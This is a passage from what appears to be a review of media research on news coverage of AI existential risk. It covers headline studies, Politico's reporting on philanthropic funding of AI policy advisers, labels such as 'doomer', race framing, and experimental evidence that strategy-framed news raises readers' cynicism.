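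The paper says that GPT-4o used the MIT categories, but the sorting prompt printed in its appendix lists 32 other categories. The prompt's definition of "existential threats" is a copy of its definition of ethical impact, which covers unequal access to AI and a lack of fairness and transparency. The list closely resembles the categories in the team's 27-country study, so the appendix may contain the wrong prompt. If a model used that definition, however, its count of existential threats would be unreliable.

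The 27-country figures are less reliable because the model scored only 0.60 overall and put about 15 percent of the test harms into clearly wrong categories. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the relevant cases, including existential risk. The 7.2 percent figure is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude, but the gap of about two points between left-wing and right-wing outlets is small enough that classification errors could have produced it.

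### Alarm in the British press

Roe and Perkins (2023) give a very different impression in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*. They collected 671 British headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023 and sorted them by hand into themes that they developed while reading. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines, or 37 percent. Neutral explanations and product news made up 26 percent, positive uses of AI 13 percent, and specific failures or misuses 11 percent. The rest were jokes, reporters' experiments with chatbots, and headlines that fitted no theme. The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

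The "impending danger" theme covers much more than extinction. Its examples include a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and one from *The Independent* that mentions Musk's warning of "annihilation" while announcing a product he planned to launch. Roe and Perkins do not give separate figures for catastrophe and lesser dangers such as job losses, so their 37 percent is not a measure of how many headlines were about catastrophe. They also do not report how often two coders agreed, which matters because the themes depend on interpretation.

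Roe and Perkins found little difference between left- and right-leaning newspapers. The share of danger headlines was 47 percent in *The Times* and 34 percent in *The Telegraph*, both right-leaning, and 32 percent in the left-leaning *Guardian*. But the *Daily Mail*, also right-leaning, had the lowest share, at 29 percent of about 30 headlines. A 2018 study of the British press had found a clearer split, with right-leaning outlets stressing economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones stressing discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins suggest that they may not have found this split because their sample was smaller and covered a shorter period.

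In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a newspaper database in June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found about 200 in the British press since 2007. The analysis was an informal reading, without a codebook or counts, and is most useful for showing who raised the alarm. The astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom appeared for years, Stephen Hawking and Musk became prominent around 2014 and 2015, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined them in 2023 after leaving Google. Nearly all were scientists, philosophers or entrepreneurs, and politicians hardly featured until Sunak's summit.

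Explanations of the danger came later than the warnings. Nerlich quotes Hawking saying in 2017 that a highly capable AI would be a problem if its goals "aren't aligned with ours", but the fullest account of alignment in the survey is a *Financial Times* article from April 2023. Nerlich, who studies the language of science, had previously met the word "alignment" only in connection with car tyres, and most newspaper readers were probably no more familiar with it.

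A search for "existential risk" finds only articles that use the phrase, so it cannot show how common they were in AI news overall. It also misses articles that use "extinction" or "annihilation" instead, and many of the articles it does find may barely discuss the risk. A pilot search for *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a dissertation on British coverage from the release of ChatGPT to 30 May 2023, found that articles containing the right keywords often mentioned the theme only in passing. A single event could also dominate the headlines for months.

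### Elite newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used hand coding to analyze 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, from July 2021 to June 2022. In 46 percent of the articles, AI's benefits were presented as outweighing its costs, and in 37 percent, its costs as outweighing its benefits. The most common complaint was that AI did not work well enough, which appeared in 53 percent of the articles. Five articles mentioned fears of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

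The balance of benefits and costs varied widely by newspaper and by who was quoted. Benefits dominated in 58 percent of the *Wall Street Journal* articles but only 29 percent of those in *The Washington Post*. When an article quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, benefits dominated 71 percent of the time. When it quoted politicians or government officials, costs dominated 63 percent of the time, which suggests that these articles were already more critical than the rest before the arguments of 2023. But there were only 35 of them, and reporters may call politicians mainly when something has gone wrong, so the figure does not show that politicians made the coverage more negative.

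In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The 1,588 articles they analysed date from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, ending 13 days before the release of ChatGPT. Eleven coders looked for six frames. The most common, at 35.5 percent, was progress, which covers AI's practical uses and its concrete dangers. Most of the statements within that frame were favourable. Scientific and technical uncertainty came next at 16 percent, followed by economic consequences at 13 percent. Ethics was the rarest.

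One study spans both periods. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises work by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on *The New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with ChatGPT but also considerable doubt. Reporters in all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as inevitable but its consequences as open. Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists ended up serving the interests of large technology companies, and that they could have given more space to people calling for radical resistance to how companies develop and introduce these systems. The summary gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how often the comparisons recurred.

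### Why the studies disagree about alarm

Roe and Perkins call the coverage they studied often sensationalist. Vicsek and colleagues call theirs cautious and focused on everyday uses, and Magalhães and Smit reject the claim that journalists systematically hyped AI. Much of this disagreement comes from the different periods they sampled. Roe and Perkins sampled the five months that included the pause letter and Altman's Senate testimony, ending on the day the extinction statement appeared. Vicsek and colleagues published in 2026, but their sample ended five months before ChatGPT's release, in a lull after AI coverage had peaked in 2019, so it is not evidence about the later period.

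The studies also counted different things. Headlines have to attract attention in a few words and may omit qualifications that appear in the article. Roe and Perkins assigned each headline one theme, while Allaham and colleagues counted an article under every risk it mentioned. Definitions of "hype" also vary. Vicsek and colleagues use it to mean exaggerated optimism, which excludes warnings about extinction.

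The classification of a story can depend heavily on the codebook. A *Telegraph* headline about Altman's testimony said that OpenAI's chief had urged senators to regulate AI "amid risk of catastrophe". Roe and Perkins classified it under impending danger. The coders in the four-country study had a frame for regulation and responsibility, and might well have used that. Vicsek and colleagues would probably have coded it as a cost. Each classification is defensible, but none shows that the story is about a chief executive asking for a law.

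Different methods can produce opposite results even from the same articles. Zai and colleagues analysed their sample a second time with software that grouped words into topics and estimated the sentiment of each. In the coverage of progress and of economic consequences, the human coders had found mostly favourable statements, but the software classed most as unfavourable. The researchers attribute this to the software's poor handling of context. For example, a sentence about AI detecting cancer reports good news but contains an unpleasant word. Anyone comparing a computer-coded study with a hand-coded one could mistake such a difference in method for a real change in press coverage.

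*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) proposes four categories that every study of a new technology could use to reduce such problems: how the news conceives of the technology, how new it seems, what using it is like, and how the news evaluates it. Sharing these categories would make findings about tone easier to compare, but none of them is designed to identify strategy coverage.

The evidence suggests that British headlines turned sharply towards danger in early 2023, although most AI news was about other things. It is harder to say whether this made the headlines alarmist. Roe and Perkins think that predictions of imminent destruction misrepresented the risk, but they did not compare the headlines with what experts believed at the time. The *Telegraph* headline was frightening, but it fairly reported what Altman had told the Senate.

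### The missing count of strategy stories

These studies say little about political coverage because most of them do not separate it from other AI news. Their samples mix reports from parliaments with product reviews, business stories and columns about chatbots. The nearest substitute is a count of how often politicians spoke, and here again the method matters more than one would like. These are the shares that Zai and colleagues found for the main groups of speakers:

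| Speaker | Coded by hand | Coded by software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 63% | 15% |
| Business | 13% | 19% |
| Scientists | 12% | 21% |
| Politicians | 3% | 33% |

The human coders counted a politician only if they offered an interpretation of AI. The software counted any named politician who was the subject of a sentence, so "Biden signed the order" would qualify even though Biden says nothing in it. The hand coding is the better measure of whose arguments readers saw. The software's figure may still be useful, since strategy stories consist largely of sentences in which politicians do things, but it cannot distinguish a story about tactics from one about the contents of a bill.

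*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a qualitative study of leading Swedish newspapers after the release of ChatGPT, reports as a preliminary finding that academics steered the debate more than the political elite did. If that was true elsewhere, reporters had fewer party positions to set against each other the way they did at Bletchley. But academics can also appear in strategy stories, for instance as members of rival camps.

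Only two projects come close to this subject. In *Framing the Future*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Gorringe (2025) coded political frames in eight Swedish and American newspapers. The American papers gave more space to deepfakes, fake news and geopolitical rivalry over AI, while the Swedish papers gave more to regulation. The American papers tended to be positive about AI in national security, and the Swedish ones were negative. But these frames are political subjects, so an article explaining what a law requires and one speculating about which minister will get the credit for it would both count as regulation.

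*The Politicization of the EU’s AI Act*, a conference abstract by Crum, proposes a more relevant project on how German, French, Dutch and Irish newspapers covered the European Union's AI law. The project examines which concerns the newspapers raised, which policy actors they focused on and how they framed conflict. It also examines whether they presented the law as a defence of Europe against outside competitors or as a choice between the interests of different Europeans. The abstract reports no results.

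There is still no reliable figure for the share of political stories about AI risk that used a strategy frame, in any country, for any part of 2022 to 2024. A team could produce one without much difficulty by collecting stories on Bletchley or SB 1047 from political desks, including the subscription services, and applying the indicators that Aalberg and colleagues recommend for election news. For now, the claim that reporters mostly covered AI risk as a political contest rests on selected examples.

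## Stories about lobbying networks, rival camps and races

The best-known strategy stories about AI risk traced the funding of people who advised governments, sorted those people into rival camps, or treated AI development as a race. Politico, whose readers largely work in politics, set the pattern for the funding stories in autumn 2023.

### Sunak's advisers

Politico published Laurie Clarke's report "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" on 14 September 2023, seven weeks before the Bletchley summit. The report raised concerns about the influence of people who feared an AI catastrophe, and about the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working with the government on the summit.

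In October 2023, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. It also reported that Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and belonged to the taskforce, had once advised Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, while living with its executive director. During that time the foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked.

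The article inferred from links like these that the taskforce might put private interests ahead of public safety. The government department responsible did not answer its questions. The article gave no example of a decision that any of these ties had changed, and it explicitly set aside the debate about whether the members were "asking the right question". Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had justified its work in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* by saying that AI safety was under-resourced while AI's abilities were accelerating. A reporter could have checked that claim without looking into the members' personal ties.

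The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites Clarke's report to argue that fears of extinction often eclipsed the harms that AI companies were already causing. That may be true of the policy fights the institute had in mind, but the news in general covered harms such as job losses and fraud far more than extinction.

### Open Philanthropy in Washington

Brendan Bordelon, who covered the technology industry's lobbying for Politico, began his series on 13 October with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It was again about Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think preventing human extinction should be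 a high priority.

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows, specialists placed temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation paid them through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it had in effect set up itself in 2022. Each of the three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

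The foundation had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a large think tank, and $97 million since 2019 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The foundation also had close ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

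The article drew its main inferences from these facts largely through critics. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw Congress's attention away from bias, misinformation and other existing harms. She also thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, objected that the fellows, whatever they believed, should not work on subjects in which their funder had an interest.

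Almost everyone named in the article denied that money had bought influence. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the group did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. RAND and CSET said donors did not control their findings. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that licensing rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies most, since smaller ones were not building them.

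Bordelon had strong evidence for the payments. He also found an August 2022 document that seemed to conflict with one of the denials. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, although it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. His evidence of influence was weaker. He did not identify a clause that a fellow had written or a senator whose mind a fellow had changed. He also reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network was promoting licences for Anthropic's benefit.

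The series also covered industry money. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 percent of the funding for six more AI fellows in the Senate. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had proposed the programme to the science association that ran it. The association said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. This article also did more to explain why Congress accepted such help. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and had little money for permanent experts.

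### Coding the October article

The October article can show what a content analysis of strategy coverage might look like. The rule below adapts definitions by Lawrence (2000), which Aalberg and colleagues report, to a story about advisers:

- **Issue:** at least half of the paragraph concerns a danger from AI, a proposed rule, or what that rule would do.
- **Strategy:** most of the paragraph concerns money, staffing, personal ties, motives, tactics or influence, including denials and refusals to comment.

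Applying this rule to the 74 paragraphs below the headline and summary gives the following result:

| Main subject | Frame | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Money, staffing, ties, motives and influence | Strategy | 64 |
| Which AI risks deserve attention | Issue | 6 |
| What licensing would do | Issue | 4 |
| How AI could cause a catastrophe | Issue | 0 |

This is only an illustration, because it covers a single article, chosen for its prominence, and no second coder checked the labels. Another reader might label five of the strategy paragraphs as issue paragraphs. One of these covers a RAND researcher's Senate testimony about existential risk, but is mostly about who he was and where he spoke. Even with those changes, strategy would account for about four-fifths of the article.

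The article comes closest to explaining the danger when it mentions, in part of a sentence about a grant, that AI might help someone develop a bioweapon. The word "alignment" appears once, referring to Open Philanthropy's sympathy with effective altruism. Existing harms get little more explanation, since Raji's list of them is only part of one sentence.

A report on funding does not have to explain machine learning, but this reporter refers to "speculative harms" in their own voice, and so takes a side on whether the danger is real without examining the evidence.

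### How others used the story

Some retellings of Bordelon's findings dropped his qualifications. Critics in his article had said that licensing could benefit leading AI companies. The New American, a conservative magazine, said in its retelling that companies were stoking fear "all with the aim" of getting policies that suited their bottom line.

The reporting also reached Congress. In a letter to RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI. In 2024 Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were influencing the administration's policy "from the inside". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which quotes the letters, cautions that officials' ties to a think tank do not prove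 that its donors dictated their opinions.

Another Washington Examiner report, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, found that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. This makes the picture of a disciplined network less convincing, though it doesn't rule out influence.

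Bordelon later covered both sides' lobbying. His early 2024 article *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported that two safety nonprofits had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Later that year, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others against strict safety rules. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as possibly nefarious. The headlines support that complaint better than the articles do. His report on the industry-funded fellows had been as suspicious in tone as the one on Horizon.

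The second article also quoted Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once said that advanced AI "freaked" him out. Lieu now said that fear was not enough to justify a law. He would first need to know exactly what danger the law would prevent, which someone who had read only about the lobbying would have struggled to explain.

### Who pays for AI journalism

By late 2025 the same suspicion had extended to the press. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was sending legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained that the reporter's salary came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. One of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was among the nonprofits in the story, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

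Tarbell places journalists, mostly early in their careers, at outlets including *Time*, Bloomberg and The Verge. Its director said that neither the centre nor its donors controlled coverage. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, also said it took no part in editorial decisions. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but suggested that editors be cautious about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, Tani's employer, had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

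The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent subjects. It did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so it could not show that the funding had changed their coverage. The Examiner presented the fellows' stories as a sign of effective altruist influence, but many of those it listed were about deepfakes, cheating, biased models and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. In 2023, critics had accused effective altruists of drawing attention away from harms like these.

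AI companies pay for journalism too. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes how nonprofit newsrooms used OpenAI's support to build tools for tasks such as translation and data analysis. Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) covers OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a daily technology show, reportedly for low hundreds of millions of dollars. Harrison Dupré's *At What Cost* reports that journalists at *The Atlantic* wrote to their managers about the magazine's licensing deal with OpenAI. Paying for software is less direct than paying the salary of someone who reports on AI, and owning a show is more direct than either. The audience has good reason to want disclosure in each case, though NBC's mistake was easy to correct and did not make its story false.

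### What "doomer" leaves out

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former effective altruist, used "doomer" fairly precisely, for people who are very confident that advanced AI will wipe out humanity by default. Bordelon quoted Torres in his article of 30 December 2023, which also circulated as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Other writers used the word more loosely. GZERO Media ran the headline "OK, Doomer" on a report about Musk, who it said had long "played it both ways". By 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was blaming public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

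Bordelon's article presented the debate as a culture clash. It described effective altruists' group houses, their tendency toward polyamory, and their supposed habit of going by three initials. Several critics called the movement a cult. The article also included defenders, such as Samuel Hammond, an economist who thought the movement deserved credit for seeing AI's importance early. Zach Graves, the executive director of the think tank where Hammond worked, the Foundation for American Innovation, was one of the article's main critics of effective altruism.

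In a *New York Times* essay, republished as Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders divided the debate more finely into "doomsayers", who feared extinction, "reformers", who worried about existing harms, and "warriors", who spoke of national security and competition with China. But these groups overlapped. Schneier and Sanders discussed Altman among the warriors, although he had signed the statement on extinction a few months earlier.

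Their essay proposed to "decode the motives" of each group from its language. It tied the doomsayers to longtermism, the view that the interests of far-future people should weigh heavily in decisions now. A reader objected that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years, so one could treat the risk as urgent without caring about the distant future.

The labels hide at least four disagreements:

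- **Likelihood.** Torres's doomers expect annihilation. Others want precautions against a risk of a few percent.
- **Warning time.** Schneier and Sanders cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that the dangers will not arrive suddenly and that people will have time to change course. If Brooks is wrong, waiting for clear evidence could be fatal.
- **Evidence.** Raji dismissed a study suggesting that chatbots could help people make bioweapons, because the same information could be found on Google. That is an argument about what AI adds, and an experiment can test it.
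- **Remedy.** Altman wanted licences and Clark did not. The Future of Life Institute wanted restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, while Meta and IBM promoted them.

Reporters who describe the dispute over remedies as a fight between two camps have to put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in one of them, though the companies don't fit easily into either. As another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out, supporters of open-source AI accuse them of using safety rules to shut out competitors, while people who want a pause accuse them of hypocrisy for building the systems they warn about.

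People concerned about existing harms could also take catastrophic risk seriously. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator who criticised talk of a "Terminator nightmare", told Politico that he was concerned about existential dangers too, but he thought the harms already happening were more immediate. He disagreed with the safety advocates largely about what Congress should do first.

### The race metaphor before and after ChatGPT

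News about AI was using the language of races long before it reached most political desks. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and used keywords to look for four frames:

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
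|---|---|---|
| Competition (a race between countries or companies) | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but more than 95 percent of AI articles used none. The competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, fell and then levelled off, while the number of AI articles grew. The researchers saw general news outlets converging on competition and warned that this could undermine international work on standards and safety. "Converging" seems too strong a word for a frame with a 1.3 percent share.

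The method also makes the counts hard to interpret as journalism. It counted words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so a warning against an arms race could count the same as a call to win one. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 occurrences, or 30 percent, while Politico supplied 32. Much of the race language therefore came from organisations promoting themselves. The figures predate ChatGPT and don't cover what happened after its release.

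The evidence for the later period consists of arguments rather than counts. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute article, Roth and Voitl say that AI reporting repeats some faults of election coverage. Horse-race stories exaggerate the strengths of leading candidates and the weaknesses of those behind, and Roth and Voitl see the same tendency in a *Wall Street Journal* article on how Apple "fell behind" in AI. They quote the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who objects that a racetrack implies progress in a straight line and that AI does not progress that way. They advise journalists to report the stakes rather than the odds, adapting a rule that the media critic Jay Rosen proposed for elections.

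Comparing coverage of the AI race to coverage of an election is useful but imperfect. An election has a date, a fixed set of candidates and a winner, whereas nobody has defined what winning at AI would mean. A report that China is six months behind is therefore less informative than it seems. The AI race can also create danger in a way that poll standings usually don't, because companies that fear losing to a rival may release a model before testing it properly. A reporter who never mentioned the competition would leave out one of the causes of the risk.

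It matters who uses the race metaphor and why. The lobbying campaign that Bordelon described in 2024 told lawmakers that strict safety rules would hand America's advantage to China. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, had already said he was unwilling to significantly slow American companies while Chinese ones raced ahead. To make the story about policy rather than who is ahead, a reporter who repeats the claim should ask which rule would slow American companies, by how much, and whether China would gain from it.

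### What funding can tell a reader

Most people cannot check a forecast about advanced AI themselves, so they have to decide whose advice to trust. Who funds the adviser is relevant to that decision. A patient would want to know that a drug company was paying the doctor who recommended its drug, and might then ask for a second opinion, even though the payment would not show that the drug was ineffective.

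The need for such reporting has grown. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported that spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists in the United States now work on AI. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) described campaign groups tied to rival AI companies fighting over a congressional candidate. Although this was a strategy story, it was clearly useful to voters who saw the advertisements.

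Both the warnings and the reassurances have money behind them, so funding alone cannot settle which are right. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt comes close to treating it as decisive. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she asks reporters to say who is issuing a warning, which ideas shaped it and who funds the people issuing it. Those requests are fair, but she also describes Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI told to make diamonds kills everyone to use their atoms, and calls such scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying any. She adds that at this point "the validity of the claims hardly matters".

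*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a student blogger, Matthew Adelstein, who argued against Sacks that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". Adelstein also noted that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers these billionaires talk about. If the billionaires' money was meant to frighten the public about extinction, much of the public was worried about other things.

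Reporters could cover both the funding behind a claim and whether the claim is true. Bordelon's December article said that Open Philanthropy had funded the researchers behind the bioweapons study and reported Raji's objection that their findings were available on Google. It could also have explained how to find out who was right, by giving one group a chatbot and a search engine, giving another only the search engine, and comparing how far each got with a harmless version of the task. Readers would then know why the funding might matter and what evidence should change their minds.

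## What strategy coverage does to readers in other areas of politics

Stories about politicians' tactics tend to make people more cynical about politics and leave them knowing less about the policies in dispute. Researchers have studied this since the early 1990s, using news about elections, health care and European integration. They have not found good evidence that such stories discourage people from taking part in politics, which was one of the original fears. How far the results apply to AI risk depends on how the stories produce these effects and which readers they affect.

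### From tactics to cynicism

The fictional story about a Senate committee vote opens with the bill's sponsor outmanoeuvring party leaders who wanted to spare their donors a fight. According to the explanation that Aalberg and colleagues summarise, such an opening leads readers to look for each politician's motives. They find selfish ones, such as winning votes, and conclude that politicians care more about their own interests than about the common good. They also remember the manoeuvring better than the bill, even if later paragraphs describe what the bill would do.

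A simpler possibility is that many strategy stories leave out what the bill would do. If the missing facts are the problem, editors could solve most of it by adding a few paragraphs about the testing rules. But if the tactics distract readers, they may skip those paragraphs.

The best-known early experiments were by Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the University of Pennsylvania. *Study examines media coverage* (1993), in the university's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, describes one of them. The researchers showed 276 people television or print news about a mayoral race in Philadelphia. Some saw a version about the issues and others a version about strategy, and all then answered questions about what they recalled and how cynical they felt about the candidates. The strategy version made people more cynical. A graduate student on the project said it also made them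 less likely to vote.

Cappella and Jamieson, in *Spiral of Cynicism*, also examined the American debate over health care reform, which is closer to a dispute over an AI bill than an election is because no candidate wins. The "spiral" of the title is self-reinforcing. Politicians see that conflict gets them coverage, and reporters believe that the public wants to read about conflict, so both offer less substance. People who keep following the news grow more cynical, and others stop following it. An experiment with a single article can test only a small part of this process.

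In their summary of four years of studies, Cappella and Jamieson wrote in *News Frames, Political Cynicism, and Media Cynicism* (1996) that strategy frames were "activating, if not creating" cynicism. Most people already suspect politicians of something, and a story may only bring that suspicion to mind. If so, the effect of one story should fade. In *Versatile citizens* (2011), a doctoral thesis on Dutch voters, Adriaansen cites a 2004 experiment by Claes de Vreese in which the effect faded.

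A rise in cynicism can be a reasonable response to the facts, though researchers usually treat it as a harm. A reader who learns that a senator changed a vote to please a donor should think less of that senator. But one story about one vote is poor evidence about politicians in general, and many questionnaires measure that general belief. They include questions about, for instance, whether politicians knowingly promise more than they can deliver.

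### Thirty-two studies combined

*The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021), a meta-analysis by Alon Zoizner of the University of Haifa, gives the most complete estimate of the effects. It combines 54 findings from 32 studies with 38,658 respondents. It includes unpublished studies, which matters because researchers are less likely to publish an experiment that found no effect.

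Zoizner reported the results as effect sizes (d), the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If scores follow a normal distribution, each effect size also shows where the average reader of strategy coverage would stand in the comparison group:

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Position in the comparison group |
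|---|---|---|
| Political cynicism | 0.32 | 63rd percentile |
| Knowledge of political substance | −0.31 | 38th percentile |
| Evaluation of the news item | −0.22 | 41st percentile |
| Political participation | No evidence of a decline | n/a |

The average reader of strategy coverage therefore knows as much about the substance as someone at about the 38th percentile of the comparison group. On a test where that group averaged 50 points, with a standard deviation of 15, readers of strategy coverage would average just over 45. The two groups would still overlap a great deal. The reader of strategy coverage would know more in about 41 percent of pairs made by drawing one person at random from each group.

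Many experiments compare a strategy story with an issue story, so a gap in cynicism could arise because issue stories make people less cynical. Adriaansen, working with de Vreese and Philip van Praag, tested for this by including a group that read nothing. Their participants were Amsterdam residents aged 18 to 25, and the experiment took place before the 2010 local elections. The other groups read a mock newspaper report about education or cycling that focused on either policy or strategy. The strategy report raised cynicism, and the policy report did not lower it. On a seven-point scale, cynicism averaged 3.81 among people who read nothing, 3.87 among those who read about policy and 4.11 among those who read about strategy.

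They also tested a report that mixed policy with strategy. Its readers' average cynicism was 3.73, no higher than that of people who had read nothing. This suggests that adding substance to a strategy story can prevent the rise in cynicism. But the reports were of similar length, so the mixed one probably also contained less strategy. The researchers did not test what readers had learned about the policies.

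Non-experimental evidence is less consistent. *The effects of strategic news on political cynicism and vote choice* (2008) surveyed 720 young voters about a referendum on European integration and found that those exposed to more strategic news were more cynical, though cynical people may prefer such news. Another part of *Versatile citizens* combined a panel survey with a content analysis of respondents' news sources. It found no general effect of strategic news, but people aged 18 to 34 became less cynical if they followed more substantive news. If that holds elsewhere, a lack of substantive news may matter at least as much as the presence of strategic news.

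### Which readers are affected most

Researchers disagree about whether political knowledge protects readers from the effects of strategy coverage. Knowledgeable readers can put a story about tactics in context and think of counterarguments, but they may also understand more easily what the story implies.

In Amsterdam, only the less knowledgeable readers became more cynical. They averaged 4.45 on cynicism after reading the strategy report and 3.85 after reading nothing, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly twice Zoizner's average effect. There was no real difference among more knowledgeable readers, who averaged 3.67 and 3.74. In *Framing democratic politics*, Jackson (2009) found a similar pattern among young people in Britain, who were given an account of the debate over adopting the euro that focused on either the issue or strategy. The strategy version raised cynicism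 only among those who were less engaged in politics, and only about politicians' motives, not the political system as a whole.

de Vreese and Elenbaas (2008), in *Media in the Game of Politics*, found a different pattern. They ran two experiments in the Netherlands in April 2007, one with 414 people on opening up health care to the market and one with 449 people on airport security. Each participant read one of four versions of an invented newspaper story. One version was about the issue, and another was about politicians' tactics. The third described a struggle between politicians and the press, and the fourth described politicians' efforts to manage their publicity. The researchers changed only the passages that carried the frame and left the rest of the story alone, so missing facts are a less likely explanation for the results than in most such experiments.

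The stories about tactics and publicity both made readers more cynical than the issue version did. The stories about publicity and the press had a stronger effect on people who knew more about politics, perhaps because a story about spin makes little sense to someone who does not know how politicians deal with reporters.

The largest study of the question, *Cynics all around?* (2013), covered the 2009 European Parliament elections in 21 countries, using 48,892 news items and two interviews with each of 22,791 people. Citizens who were less aware of the campaign became more cynical. Strategy news affected cynicism in countries with higher-quality government. The abstract doesn't explain why, but people under a corrupt government may already assume the worst of politicians, so they learn nothing new from a story about tactics.

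These studies measured different things. Jackson looked at engagement, the Amsterdam experiments used a short quiz about the city's government, and the 21-country study measured awareness of one campaign. Together they suggest that ordinary strategy stories have more effect on people who follow politics less, while stories about spin may have more effect on people who follow it closely. Few studies support either conclusion, and the second rests on just one pair of experiments.

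### Does strategy coverage attract people who would otherwise skip politics?

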